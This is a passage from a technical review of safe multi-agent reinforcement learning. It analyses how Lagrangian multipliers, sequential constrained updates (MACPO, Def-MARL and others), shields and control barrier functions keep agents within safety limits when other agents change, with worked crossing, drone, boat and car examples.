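Suppose that B stops exploring after those 13 updates, when λ is 31.2. A is yielding and has no collisions, so each update subtracts only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If A learns about B only through its own costs, it gets no evidence that B has changed while it yields. It keeps yielding for 23 more updates, or 23,000 encounters, and earns 1 in each encounter when it could safely have earned 2. Because the limit is strict, the multiplier can rise by as much as 99.9 in one update but can never fall by more than 0.1, so A can remain cautious long after its partners stop exploring.

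In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents on StarCraft battles and on simulated robots with a speed limit, using one multiplier for the whole team. When the speed limit was tight, the multiplier rose too slowly for the robots to meet it. With a step size ten times larger, they met the limit but earned less reward. When the weight on cost was five times the level where cost and reward count equally, the StarCraft agents avoided combat and won no battles. The enemy in those battles follows a fixed script, so a multiplier can be hard to tune even before opponents begin to learn.

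Shmueli and Shperberg's method trains mostly in a learned simulator but sets the multiplier from costs measured in real episodes. They show that the gap between simulated and real cost is the sum of two errors, one in the simulator's prediction of the cost at each step and one in its prediction of where each step leads. Because the multiplier is based on measured cost, it is still adjusted towards the real limit when the simulator is wrong. This also applies when other agents have changed since the simulator learned their behaviour, although measured costs reflect only what has already happened.

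Sometimes exploration makes the limit unreachable. If both vehicles pick at random in 10% of encounters, each goes at least 5% of the time, even if both intend to yield. Their collision rate is then at least 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. No intended policy can meet the limit, so λ rises at every update. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) reports this outcome in a task for exploring robots. Agents that received a bonus for randomness in their actions failed to meet the limit, their multipliers grew without bound, and they performed worst of the methods compared. The paper instead proposes a bonus for varied observations, which encourages agents to explore new situations without making each action more random.

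Exploration can also undo a safety check. The algorithm of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues corrects the agents' joint action to avoid collisions and only then adds exploration noise, so the action the agents take is not exactly the one that was checked. The researchers still saw no violations in training under normal conditions, but this experimental result does not guarantee that none can occur.

### Experiments with changed partners

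The most direct evidence comes from testing one trained policy with different partners. *CoPark* (2026) trained vehicles to park by self-play, in which copies of the same policy learn by interacting with each other. When the other vehicles were copies of itself, the finished policy collided in 3.6% of tests. The rate was 4.1% with vehicles that react according to a standard driving formula, and 6.0% with replayed recordings of vehicles, which cannot react. The standard deviations over five training runs were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, so the difference between the two reactive kinds of partner may be chance, but the increase from 3.6% to 6.0% is larger than these deviations. A 5% limit on collisions would have held with both reactive kinds of partner and failed with the recordings.

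Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often traffic conditions changed in a simulated motorway merge. The conditions included traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and observation noise, and stayed constant within each episode. Without a safety mechanism, agents trained with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, collided in 5.55% of episodes when conditions never changed and in 19.12% when conditions had a 50% chance of changing before each episode. For PPO, a policy gradient method, the collision rate rose from 5.44% to 16.56%.

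The study also compared safety mechanisms when conditions had a 30% chance of changing per episode, averaging the results over both algorithms. The collision rate was 17.52% with no mechanism, 6.72% with a fixed constraint, and 2.74% with a constraint that depended on an estimate of current conditions. The full method, which also forecasts conditions and allows for forecast errors, reduced the rate to 0.21% and earned a higher reward than the fixed constraint. The fixed constraint therefore prevented most collisions but still allowed about thirty times as many as the full method.

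However, each setting had only three training runs, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the experiment does not isolate which part of the conditions matters. The other drivers do not learn, so a forecaster can discover a regular pattern in their behaviour, which learning partners may not provide. The paper's summary across road layouts also seems to contain mislabelled rows. The detailed results for merging average 11.76% without the safety mechanism and 0.34% with it, but the summary lists those figures under "highway".

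*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) similarly found the fewest violations with constraints that adapt to conditions. One of its mechanisms compares how fast the agent must adapt to stay safe with an estimate of how fast it can adapt. If the agent is too slow, the mechanism makes it more cautious. This addresses the lag directly if the estimate is accurate.

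Partners can change in number as well as in policy. Papoudakis and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had tested any of the methods in their survey with a changing number of agents. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained policies with three agents and tested them with more agents on a map of the same size. The learned methods it used for comparison failed to stay safe, while its own method, which restricts agents to safe movements, continued to work.

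More self-play does not necessarily fix the problem. *CounterPlay* (2026) points out that a driving policy trained by self-play meets only copies of itself, and reports that problems with yielding and running out of time persisted after 100 billion steps. Its method returns to a point before a failure and searches for a different driving style that would have avoided the failure. Compared with continued training, this raised the benchmark score by 10.0 points against replayed traffic but by only 5.7 against cautious traffic from the same family of policies.

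Some changes do little harm. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving policies by self-play on the map of an unfamiliar city, using an estimate of its traffic density. Moderate errors in the estimate made almost no difference to success or realism, though large errors clearly lowered the success rate.

None of these driving and robot tests lets partners keep learning against a finished policy. The paper on entropic exploration comes closer. Its simulated tasks include a learning adversary, and it reports that the adversary made the other agents' performance brittle.

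### What the remedies do for a constraint

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort methods for dealing with nonstationarity into five families, in order of increasing sophistication. Their survey is mainly about reward, and a method that recovers lost reward may still be too slow to prevent violations of a safety limit.

The simplest methods treat the other agents as part of a fixed environment. In fictitious play, for example, an agent counts how often another player has chosen each action and assumes that these frequencies will continue. If B yields in 900 encounters and then goes in the next 100, A estimates q at 0.1 and concludes that it can go in 1% of encounters. But if B now always goes, A's collision rate is 0.01, ten times the limit.

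Other methods give recent experience more weight. WoLF-PHC, a variant of Q-learning, does this by adjusting its learning rate as the other agents change, but it loses its convergence guarantee when they use a different algorithm. A related approach detects a change and then relearns, and *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to teams. Favoring recent experience works well for frequent events but poorly for rare harms. Suppose that A's collision rate doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 per encounter. Over 1,000 encounters, the expected number of collisions rises from one to two, but A would see two or more in 26% of cases even without a change. Over 10,000 encounters, the expected number rises from 10 to 20, so A would have had about 10 extra collisions by the time it collected this much data. An alarm set at 15 collisions would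 still miss the change about 10% of the time and go off falsely about 8% of the time.

Meta-learning is meant to shorten the delay by training an agent to adapt after only a few updates. Papoudakis and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed simpler ways of adapting when agents played a series of games against the same opponent and could learn only between games. The agent still needs some experience of the new behaviour before it can respond.

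If A knows which types of partner exist, it can prepare a policy for each. At the crossing, it could always go if B always yields, go in 4% of encounters if B is an explorer with q = 0.025, and go in 0.1% if B always goes. But if A mistakes a driver who always goes for an explorer, its collision rate is 0.04, or 40 times the limit. A can avoid this by always preparing for the most dangerous type, which is in effect a worst-case constraint, but it then earns 1.001 instead of 2 per encounter with a driver who always yields. The guarantee also no longer holds if B is a type that isn't on A's list.

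An agent can also learn a model of the others from observation and use it to predict its costs. The model should include a margin for uncertainty. If B has yielded in 1,000 encounters in a row, the best single estimate of q is zero, which would permit A to go every time. But values of q up to about 0.003 are still plausible at the 95% level, and to allow for them A could go in only a third of encounters. B would have to yield about 3,000 times in a row before A could always go. This assumes that B's policy stayed the same throughout. Papoudakis and colleagues add that many of these methods need access to the other agents' observations and actions, which is reasonable in training but often unrealistic afterwards.

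A critic that takes every agent's action as input, as in MADDPG, removes part of the problem during training. The immediate cost of both vehicles going is always 1, whatever their policies are, so the critic's estimate of it does not become outdated. But A's constraint also depends on how often both vehicles go, which changes with B's policy.

The most ambitious methods predict how the other agents will reason or learn. In LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), an agent chooses its policy to maximise the reward it will get after the other agent's next learning step. Papoudakis and colleagues write this objective as V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies and Δθ₂ is the other agent's predicted update. An agent could likewise require its cost to stay within the constraint's limit after that update.

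At the crossing, let p and q be the probabilities that A and B go. B's expected reward rises by 1 − 11p for each unit increase in q. Suppose that q is 0.025 and that B's learning step is 0.05 times this slope. If A goes in 4% of encounters, it meets its limit now, but B's update raises q to 0.053 and A's collision rate to more than twice the limit. To stay within the limit after the update, A can go in at most about 1.5% of encounters. It could also go in more than about 12%, because B would then learn to yield more often, but A would break the limit before the update. At 13%, its present collision rate is more than three times the limit.

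LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, or a good estimate of them, and the versions that Papoudakis and colleagues list handle only two agents. They also cite examples in which LOLA fails to converge to a stable outcome. If A predicted B's update wrongly, A's constraint would again hold only against a policy that B does not have.

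## How do teams learn while keeping their constraints?

A designer who trains every agent can decide which ones change, in what order and by how much, so the agents do not have to predict each other's learning. Most algorithms for safe multi-agent learning rely on this control. They train a team with a common reward, usually in a simulator, and the agents then act separately.

Suppose both vehicles at the crossing belong to one fleet. A goes in 2% of encounters and B in 2.5%, so their collision rate is 0.0005, half of A's limit. Without breaking the limit, A could increase to 4%, or B could increase to 5%. If both do so in the same round of training, the rate rises to 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, twice the limit, even though each change would have been safe on its own. If they take turns and A moves to 4% first, the rate reaches the limit of exactly 0.001, so B stays at 2.5%.

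### One agent at a time

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) built the MACPO algorithm on this principle in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. MACPO combines a scheme for updating a team's agents one after another with constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

MACPO uses the advantage of a joint action, which is the amount by which its expected total reward exceeds the average under the current policies. The advantage splits exactly into one part per agent:

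A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

The advantage of a joint action is the sum of one part per agent. Each part is the change in expected team reward from that agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it and assuming those after it still follow their current policies. At the crossing, suppose the team's reward is the sum of both vehicles' rewards, which is −20 if both go and 2 otherwise. If each vehicle currently goes or yields with equal probability, the expected reward is −3.5, so the advantage of "A goes, B yields" is 5.5. When A goes, the expected reward falls from −3.5 to −9, so A's part is −5.5. When B then yields, the reward rises from −9 to 2, so B's part is 11, and the two parts add up to 5.5. Unlike a private share of a collision cost, B's part depends on A's action.

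Each round of the exact algorithm has four steps:

1. The team acts with its current policies, and the algorithm computes the advantages for the common reward and for each agent's own costs.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent looks for the policy that most improves its part of the team's advantage, minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy. The new policy must keep the agent's own expected cost within its limit. It must also be close enough to the old one to keep every other agent within its limit.
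4. The next agent does the same, taking the first agent's new policy as given and deducting the room that the first agent has used. The round ends when every agent has had a turn.

The algorithm measures the distance between an old policy p and a new policy q by the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), in any state. For small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. If B's probability of going rises from 2.5% to 5%, the divergence is 0.008. If it rises only to 2.6%, a change 25 times smaller, the divergence is 0.00002, which is 400 times smaller.

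Gu and colleagues then bound agent i's new expected cost:

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated effect of i's own change + ν × (sum of all agents' divergences)

The factor ν is 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest amount by which any of agent i's actions raises or lowers its expected cost. Gu and colleagues use this bound to prove that if the team starts with safe policies, then after every round the expected reward is at least as high as before and every agent's expected cost is within its limit. This guarantee covers the policies used during training as well as the final ones, but it applies only to averages.

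The permitted steps are tiny. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, ν is 39,600. If an agent's cost is 0.1 below its limit, the divergences may total at most about 0.0000025. A teammate that currently chooses between two actions with equal probability could use up that whole allowance by raising the probability of one action from 50% to 50.1%.

### What weakens the guarantee

The version that Gu and colleagues ran with neural networks allows larger steps. It caps the average divergence over sampled states at a fixed amount per update, and replaces reward and cost with linear approximations around the current policy. Each agent checks only its own cost, and the terms that protect the other agents' limits are dropped. If the approximations lead to a policy that breaks the limit, the agent takes a recovery step that lowers its cost and ignores the reward.

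*SafeDiSTL* concludes that MACPO can't guarantee that its constraints hold in every episode, because of sampling error, local approximations and the limited search for a step size. Even the exact algorithm wouldn't guarantee this, because it constrains an average rather than each episode.

The theoretical bound on an agent's cost can also fail when another agent changes its policy. In the model of Gu and colleagues, an agent's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action, so the cost of a collision has to be assigned to the state that follows it. Suppose that A always goes, B always yields, and A incurs a cost of 1 in the state after a collision. As long as B never goes, neither of A's actions affects its expected cost, so M and ν are both zero. If B then starts to go in 2.5% of encounters while A's policy stays the same, the bound on A's expected cost is still zero, but the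 true value is 0.025γ.

The proof wrongly treats the advantage for A's cost as a function of A's action alone, although B's action also affects the next state. Adding the drift derived earlier, C_max/(1 − γ)² × ΣDⱼ, for all the other agents could repair the bound. But this term grows linearly with their policy changes, not quadratically, so the permitted steps become even smaller. In the example with γ = 0.99 and 0.1 to spare, a teammate could move only from 50% to 50.001% if C_max is 1.

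### A multiplier for each agent

Gu and colleagues also proposed MAPPO-Lagrangian, which keeps the sequence of updates but gives each agent a Lagrange multiplier for each of its costs. Each agent takes a few gradient steps on its policy and its multipliers, then the next agent does the same. To keep the steps small, the algorithm uses clipping, a technique from PPO that removes the benefit of changing an action's probability by more than a set percentage.

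MAPPO-Lagrangian is much simpler to compute than MACPO because it doesn't need MACPO's matrix of second derivatives, whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters in an agent's network. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian takes less computing time on most of the challenging tasks but does not guarantee that hard constraints are met.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* also says that the starting values of the method's multipliers don't matter because the multipliers adapt. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in the official code, where the step size for the multiplier λ is only 10⁻⁷. If the cost stayed 1 above its limit, λ would need a million updates to rise by 0.1, so its starting value largely determines the outcome. When their own version started from the official value of λ, it ignored the constraint until they raised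 the step size to 0.003. Training then became less stable.

### Tests on simulated robots

To test both algorithms, Gu and colleagues created Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each agent controls some of the joints of a robot, such as a four-legged "ant". In one task the ant runs down a corridor nine metres wide. Each step has a cost of 1 if the ant is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or has fallen over.

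In five training runs per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both brought costs down to about zero, while three methods without constraints kept violating the limits. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally received more reward. HAPPO, one of the unconstrained methods, received the most reward on every task. MACPO's guarantee did not apply to these runs because it requires a safe starting policy, and they began with unsafe ones.

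Later methods aimed to do the same with less computation. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MAFOCOPS, which first computes the ideal new policy by multiplying each action's old probability by a factor that grows with the action's reward advantage and shrinks with its cost advantage. It then trains the agent's network to imitate that policy. The paper cites an approximate bound on the worst violation from MACPO, so the bound has the same gap.

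Zhao and colleagues set the limits for the MuJoCo tasks at half the cost that standard methods incurred early in training. All three constrained algorithms met these limits, and MAFOCOPS earned the most reward overall. MACPO performed worse when six agents controlled the robot, which they attribute to its computations becoming more complex. However, adding agents did not always make a task harder, since each agent then had fewer joints to control.

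Zhao and colleagues also used Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, in which agents control robot hands that pass or turn objects. MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer to become safe there, and on one task its safety cost dropped suddenly along with its reward. It also needed different settings for different kinds of MuJoCo task, while the other two constrained algorithms used the same settings throughout. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues left MACPO out of their comparison because earlier work had found that it performed much like MAPPO-Lagrangian but took far longer to train.

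### Zero violations instead of an average

Zhang and colleagues argue that real robots need a hard constraint, and they define safety as no agent entering its forbidden set at any step. An average constraint with a limit of zero could express this, but it would make training unstable. Because costs are never negative, the multiplier would rise after every violation and never fall, so each further violation would cause a larger change to the policy.

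Their algorithm, Def-MARL, replaces the multiplier with a budget. Let J(π) be the task cost, such as the time that the drones take to reach their goals, and let h(π) be the worst violation by any agent at any step. If every agent keeps clear of danger, h(π) is negative. The algorithm looks for the smallest budget z that satisfies

min over π of max{h(π), J(π) − z} ≤ 0

This is the epigraph form of the problem. For example, a drone has three routes:

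| Route | Task cost J | Worst violation h |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 7 | −0.1 |
| Long | 10 | −1 |

With a budget of 6, the larger of the two quantities is 0.2 for the short route, 1 for the middle route and 4 for the long one. All three are above zero, so no route is both safe and within the budget. With a budget of 7, the middle route's value falls to zero, so 7 is the smallest workable budget. With a budget of 12, the long route has the lowest value because the larger budget leaves room for extra clearance. Because the budget z is subtracted from the task cost instead of multiplying the violation, a large z does not produce large policy changes.

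Def-MARL trains on data from the whole team and learns a policy that takes a budget, z, as an input. When the agents act, each one finds the smallest budget at which it expects not to violate its constraints. The agents should then share these budgets and all adopt the largest. Skipping this exchange changed the safety rate by at most 1.1 percentage points in six simulated tasks, but it removes the theoretical guarantee that the result is optimal.

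Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with MAPPO-Lagrangian and a fixed penalty for violations on eight simulated tasks, with three training runs each and 32 starting positions. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious of the other methods and performed the tasks much better, using the same settings throughout. The other methods often violated the constraint when safety had a small weight. Larger weights kept the agents safe, but in one task the agents no longer went to their goals.

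The safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run. In the six tasks with three agents, it was between 97.9% and 99.0%, so up to 6% of runs could have contained a violation in the task with the lowest rate. Policies trained with eight agents reached 99.5% with 512 agents at the same density, so two or three agents still became unsafe in an average run. A safety margin helps allow for errors in the predicted violations. In one task, the largest margin raised the safety rate from 93.4% to 100% but also increased the task cost by about a quarter.

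The researchers also flew small Crazyflie drones. When three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals, Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting positions. The researchers compared it with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead using a known model of the drones' motion. A version with one central planner for all three drones never succeeded, because it sent only the drone closest to the goals. When goals were assigned in advance, model predictive control succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine runs with seven drones.

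In another task, two drones had to keep a moving target in sight without getting too close to it. Def-MARL lost sight of the target for 85.5 time steps on average, compared with 206 for the central planner, and neither had a safety violation in 16 runs. But 16 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17% at the 95% confidence level. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out disturbances and communication delays and guarantees safety only for exactly optimal policies and predictions.

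### Safe states, team limits and neighbours

A state can satisfy the constraints and still make a later violation unavoidable, such as when a vehicle is ten metres from a wall and needs twenty to stop. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) addresses this by having the team learn a controlled invariant set, which contains only states from which the team can stay safe indefinitely. Each agent has a task policy and a safety policy, which ignores reward. Within the set, the task policy may choose only actions after which the team could still stay safe by switching to its safety policies. Outside the set, the task policy copies the safety policy.

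The agents take turns improving both kinds of policy. With ten agents and five actions each, this takes 50 comparisons per state instead of the 9,765,625 needed to compare every joint action. The exact algorithm converges to a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the team's reward by changing only its own policy while keeping the team in the safe set. However, the safe set may be smaller than necessary. Suppose two robots carrying a load are sliding towards an edge. They can stop only if both brake, and the load tips over if just one does. If neither robot's safety policy brakes, neither can improve the outcome alone, so the algorithm may wrongly exclude the state from the safe set.

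The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the algorithm can compute exactly which actions are safe. MADAC, the neural-network version, cannot compute this, so it uses a Lagrange multiplier instead. Li and Azizan report that MADAC had higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods, though some violations remained.

*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* introduces limits on the whole team's cost because one collision can make the entire team fail. With individual limits, each agent has its own multiplier and estimates its costs from local information. A team limit uses one multiplier and one cost estimate based on all agents' information. This estimate is usually more accurate, but its input grows with the number of agents. A team limit also doesn't control how harm is distributed, so one agent could account for all of it.

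The paper extends MACPO's cost bound to team limits, but the bound again counts the direct effect of only one agent's change. In a single encounter at the crossing, where γ = 0, the term for the other agents is zero. The paper's algorithm, E2C, adds to MAPPO-Lagrangian the bonus for varied observations described earlier. In six kinds of simulated task, it reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50% while matching or exceeding the task performance of the methods it was compared with.

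For large teams, constrained policy optimisation could use only information from each agent's neighbourhood. If 100 vehicles each shift their policies by 0.001, their shifts add up to 0.1, but those of four neighbours add up to 0.004. If only the neighbours' shifts counted, an agent could take larger steps for the same bound on its cost. Like the local cost tables described earlier, this relies on distant vehicles having little effect, and the bound must allow for any effect they do have.

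### When one agent is outside the scheme

These methods control nonstationarity by controlling every learner, and they differ in what the agents share and in when they are supposed to be safe:

| Method | Who must run it | What training shares | When the constraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | All agents, in sequence | Estimate of team reward, updated policies | Claimed for every round; approximate in practice |
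| MAPPO-Lagrangian | All agents, in sequence | Same as MACPO | No guarantee; in tests, after early training |
| MAFOCOPS | All agents, in sequence | Same as MACPO | Approximate bound for every round |
| Def-MARL | All agents, with the same trained policy | Data from all agents, estimate of task cost | After training, if policy and predictions are optimal |
| MADAC | All agents, each with two policies | Estimates of reward and safety from all agents' actions | At convergence in the exact version; no guarantee with networks |
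| E2C | All agents | Estimate of team reward; with a team limit, also the cost estimate and multiplier | No guarantee; fewer violations in tests |

At the crossing, an algorithm that updates the vehicles in turn stops B from going more often once the collision rate has reached A's limit. If another company controls B, this restriction doesn't apply, and A can respond only after B's policy has changed. A could leave a margin below its limit, but the margin it needs depends on how much B's policy will change, which is unknown. Only the worst-case policy of going in 0.1% of encounters is safe against any change.

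The other methods have the same weakness. In Li and Azizan's approach, a state counts as safe if the whole team could switch to its safety policies, so two vehicles may approach each other at a speed that is safe only if both brake. If one of them doesn't run the algorithm, the other may already be unable to avoid a crash.

In some of the drone experiments, each drone planned for itself and assumed that the others would keep their current velocity. When planning this way in the task of watching a moving target, the two drones stayed safe in only 7 of 16 runs, compared with all 16 when one planner controlled both.

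## Can blocking unsafe actions guarantee safety whatever others do?

Another approach leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and uses a filter to check each action just before it takes effect. The filter can enforce a hard constraint even on a badly trained policy. A few filters also protect against uncontrolled agents, but only under strict assumptions, and they usually require the protected agent to give way.

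### Computing which states are safe

To build a shield, the designer needs a model that lists the forbidden states and, for every state and action, all the states that could come next. An algorithm then finds the states from which the agent can still avoid the forbidden ones. It starts with every state that isn't forbidden, removes those in which every action might lead out of the set, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. In each remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the agent inside the set. The shield allows only such actions and replaces or removes the rest.

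For example, suppose a vehicle is heading towards a wall. Its speed is the number of cells it moves per step, and it can change its speed by at most one before each move. At speed 2 with no free cells ahead, it must move at least one cell and hits the wall, so the first pass removes this state. At speed 3 with two free cells, it can avoid a crash on the next move only by slowing to 2, which leads to the state already removed, so the second pass removes this state too. At speed 3 with three free cells, it can slow to 2, 1 and then 0, stopping before the wall. The shield therefore has to act early, for instance by preventing a vehicle at speed 2 with five free cells from accelerating, because it would then be at speed 3 with two free cells.

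The model includes what could happen but not how likely it is, which protects a shield from the nonstationarity described earlier. If the model already includes every action vehicle B might take, it makes no difference to the shield whether B goes in 2.5% of encounters or in half of them.

### One shield for everyone, or one each

Suppose A's constraint at the crossing is hard, so the vehicles must never go at the same time. A central shield that receives both proposed actions has to block only one of the four combinations. But it needs control over both vehicles, and the number of joint actions it has to handle grows with the number of vehicles.

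Separate shields don't need central control, but each must keep its vehicle safe whatever the other vehicle does. Going is safe for A only if B yields. A's shield can't guarantee that, so it always makes A yield, and B's shield likewise always makes B yield. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a game with the same pattern to show that separate shields can rule out the best safe joint action. In three of the paper's six simulated environments, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen safety rule.

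Their solution is a contract with one promise per agent, such as "B always yields". Each agent's shield enforces that agent's promise and may rely on the others' promises. Before training, an algorithm checks that the promises together imply the safety rule. It also checks that the agents can keep them, using the same repeated removal of states as before. In every state that remains, each agent must have a list of permitted actions, and any combination of actions from these lists must lead to a state that also remains. The promises may depend on each other circularly because the algorithm checks the whole contract at once.

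In one of the environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A separate shield for the runner has to allow for the others stepping off their plates, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. If a contract requires the other two to stay on their plates, the runner can go through.

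A contract must specify which agent gives way. At the crossing, A's list can include "go" only if B's list doesn't, since otherwise both agents could go. Adalat and colleagues therefore prepare a library of contracts, and a bandit algorithm tries them during training and favours those that have recently brought the team more reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, which preserves the safety guarantee. In the largest environments, the search considered up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390. Where separate shields were possible, contracts earned more reward than the shields did and came close to the reward of a centrally controlled team. The best safe policy is available only if some contract in the library permits it, and there is no proof that the bandit will find that contract.

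The safety proof holds only if every agent runs its shield, the model includes every possible outcome, and each agent can work out its own list of allowed actions from what it observes. If a human drives B and has made no commitment about how B will act, A's shield may allow A to go at the same time as B.

### One inequality for two vehicles

Positions and speeds vary continuously, which makes it impractical to list every state. A control barrier function replaces the list with a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter requires that

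dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. Among the controls that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed.

Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, built such a filter for uncrewed boats. For two boats at distance d with a safety distance r, they set h = d² − r², with r = 15 metres and α = 1 per second. If the boats head straight towards each other at speeds v_A and v_B, the condition becomes

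v_A + v_B ≤ (d² − r²)/(2d)

At a distance of 17 metres, the right-hand side limits the sum of the two speeds to 1.88 metres per second, so how fast A may approach depends on what it assumes about B. If B cooperates and takes half the allowance, A can approach at 0.94 metres per second. If B ignores A and keeps going at 1 metre per second, A can approach at 0.88. But if B might approach at its top speed of 2 metres per second, A has to back away at 0.12.

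Paine and colleagues assume the worst case, so the boats don't need to share their plans. Each boat does need to know where its neighbours are and how fast they can move and turn. It must also be at least as fast as they are, because at exactly 15 metres, A has to retreat as fast as B approaches. Even a fast boat can't keep its distance if two others close in from opposite sides. When no control satisfies every inequality, the filter relaxes the conflicting ones as little as possible, and the guarantee no longer holds.

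They simulated boats crossing a circle 64 metres wide at the same time. They compared the barrier with behaviour based on the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and with a combination of the two:

| Per 100,000 encounters | Passes under 10 m | Passes under 3 m (collisions) | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Barrier only | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
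| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The barrier prevented all collisions, but there were 174 close passes at 10 metres or less, inside its safety distance of 15 metres. The simulation included wind, waves and poor turning at low thrust, which the barrier's model of the boat's own motion leaves out. All the simulated boats were trying to avoid each other, so the simulation did not test the worst case.

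A trial on the water came closer. Three uncrewed boats shared the circle with a small boat whose human driver drove as straight as possible and did not always follow the rules. Over about an hour, the uncrewed boats avoided each other and the human-driven boat. However, a driver who holds a straight course is only ignoring the other boats, not trying to hit them.

### How much room braking takes

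The boats' filter assumes that a boat can change its velocity instantly. Cars need distance to brake, which makes the worst-case assumption restrictive. Suppose car A follows car B at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). A can brake at 6 m/s² and needs half a second to react, unless B signals that it is about to brake.

| What B does | B stops in | A stops in | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates: announces its braking, and both brake at 6 m/s² together | 33.3 m | 33.3 m | 0 m |
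| Ignores A: brakes at 6 m/s² without warning | 33.3 m | 43.3 m | 10 m |
| Does its worst: brakes at 10 m/s² without warning | 20 m | 43.3 m | 23.3 m |

In the worst case, A needs more than twice the gap it would need behind a driver who ignores A. A gap of 23 metres also leaves room for other drivers to move in. If a five-metre car pulls into the middle, A is only about nine metres behind it and must drop back another 14.

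A barrier that checks only one step ahead can also leave too little room to brake. Suppose the filter acts every 0.1 seconds and lets the clearance shrink by at most 20% per step. A car approaches a stopped vehicle at 10 metres per second, covering one metre per step. The filter doesn't make it brake until the clearance falls to five metres, but stopping at 6 m/s² takes 8.3 metres. Soon afterwards, no available control can meet the 20% limit.

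A filter is recursively feasible if obeying it now ensures that a permitted control will still exist at every later step. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) achieve this in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* by always keeping an emergency manoeuvre available. At each step, the filter predicts what would happen if the car applied the proposed control once and every vehicle then braked as hard as possible along its route until it stopped. The filter limits how quickly the smallest clearance in this prediction may shrink. If a car starts in a state where braking keeps everyone safe, braking remains a permitted control at every later step.

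Each car can compute its own control once every vehicle has broadcast its state and route. The filter divides the spare clearance between two cars in advance and gives the larger share to the one approaching the other. If they have five spare metres, and one car may use four while the other may use one, they can come at most five metres closer, and neither needs to know what the other decides.

In simulations on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the filter prevented all collisions by policies that were unsafe without it. Existing filters allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or braked fully far more often. Xu and colleagues also used the emergency prediction as a training reward. Without a filter, policies trained this way had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map they had learned and 0.59 on the other map, so training alone did not make them safe on a new map. In a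 comparison based on recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, the filtered policies had no collisions and cut the median travel time by 14%.

The guarantee does not extend to human drivers. It assumes that all vehicles cooperate, run the filter and share their data without delay. A driver who accelerates when predicted to brake takes more than their share of the clearance, and even full braking by the other car may then come too late. The proof also uses a simplified model of the car's motion and covers only the moments when the filter acts. A car at the speed limit of 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between one such moment and the next.

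### Constraint-manifold control

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* uses a learned planner to give each agent a nearby target every few steps, and a fixed controller to move the agent towards it safely. For each safety constraint h ≤ 0, the controller adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 such that h + μ = 0, so μ measures how far h is below its limit. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller removes any part of the proposed motion that would leave this surface. The closer the slack is to zero, the more slowly it can shrink, so the agent does not reach the boundary of the safe region.

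A direct formula gives the safe control, whereas a standard barrier filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. Training took 8 to 10 hours, compared with more than five days for a barrier filter. In the main tests, between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents stayed safe for a whole run. According to the paper, the remaining violations were under 2% and came from discrete time steps, limited observation and each agent considering only its nearest neighbours.

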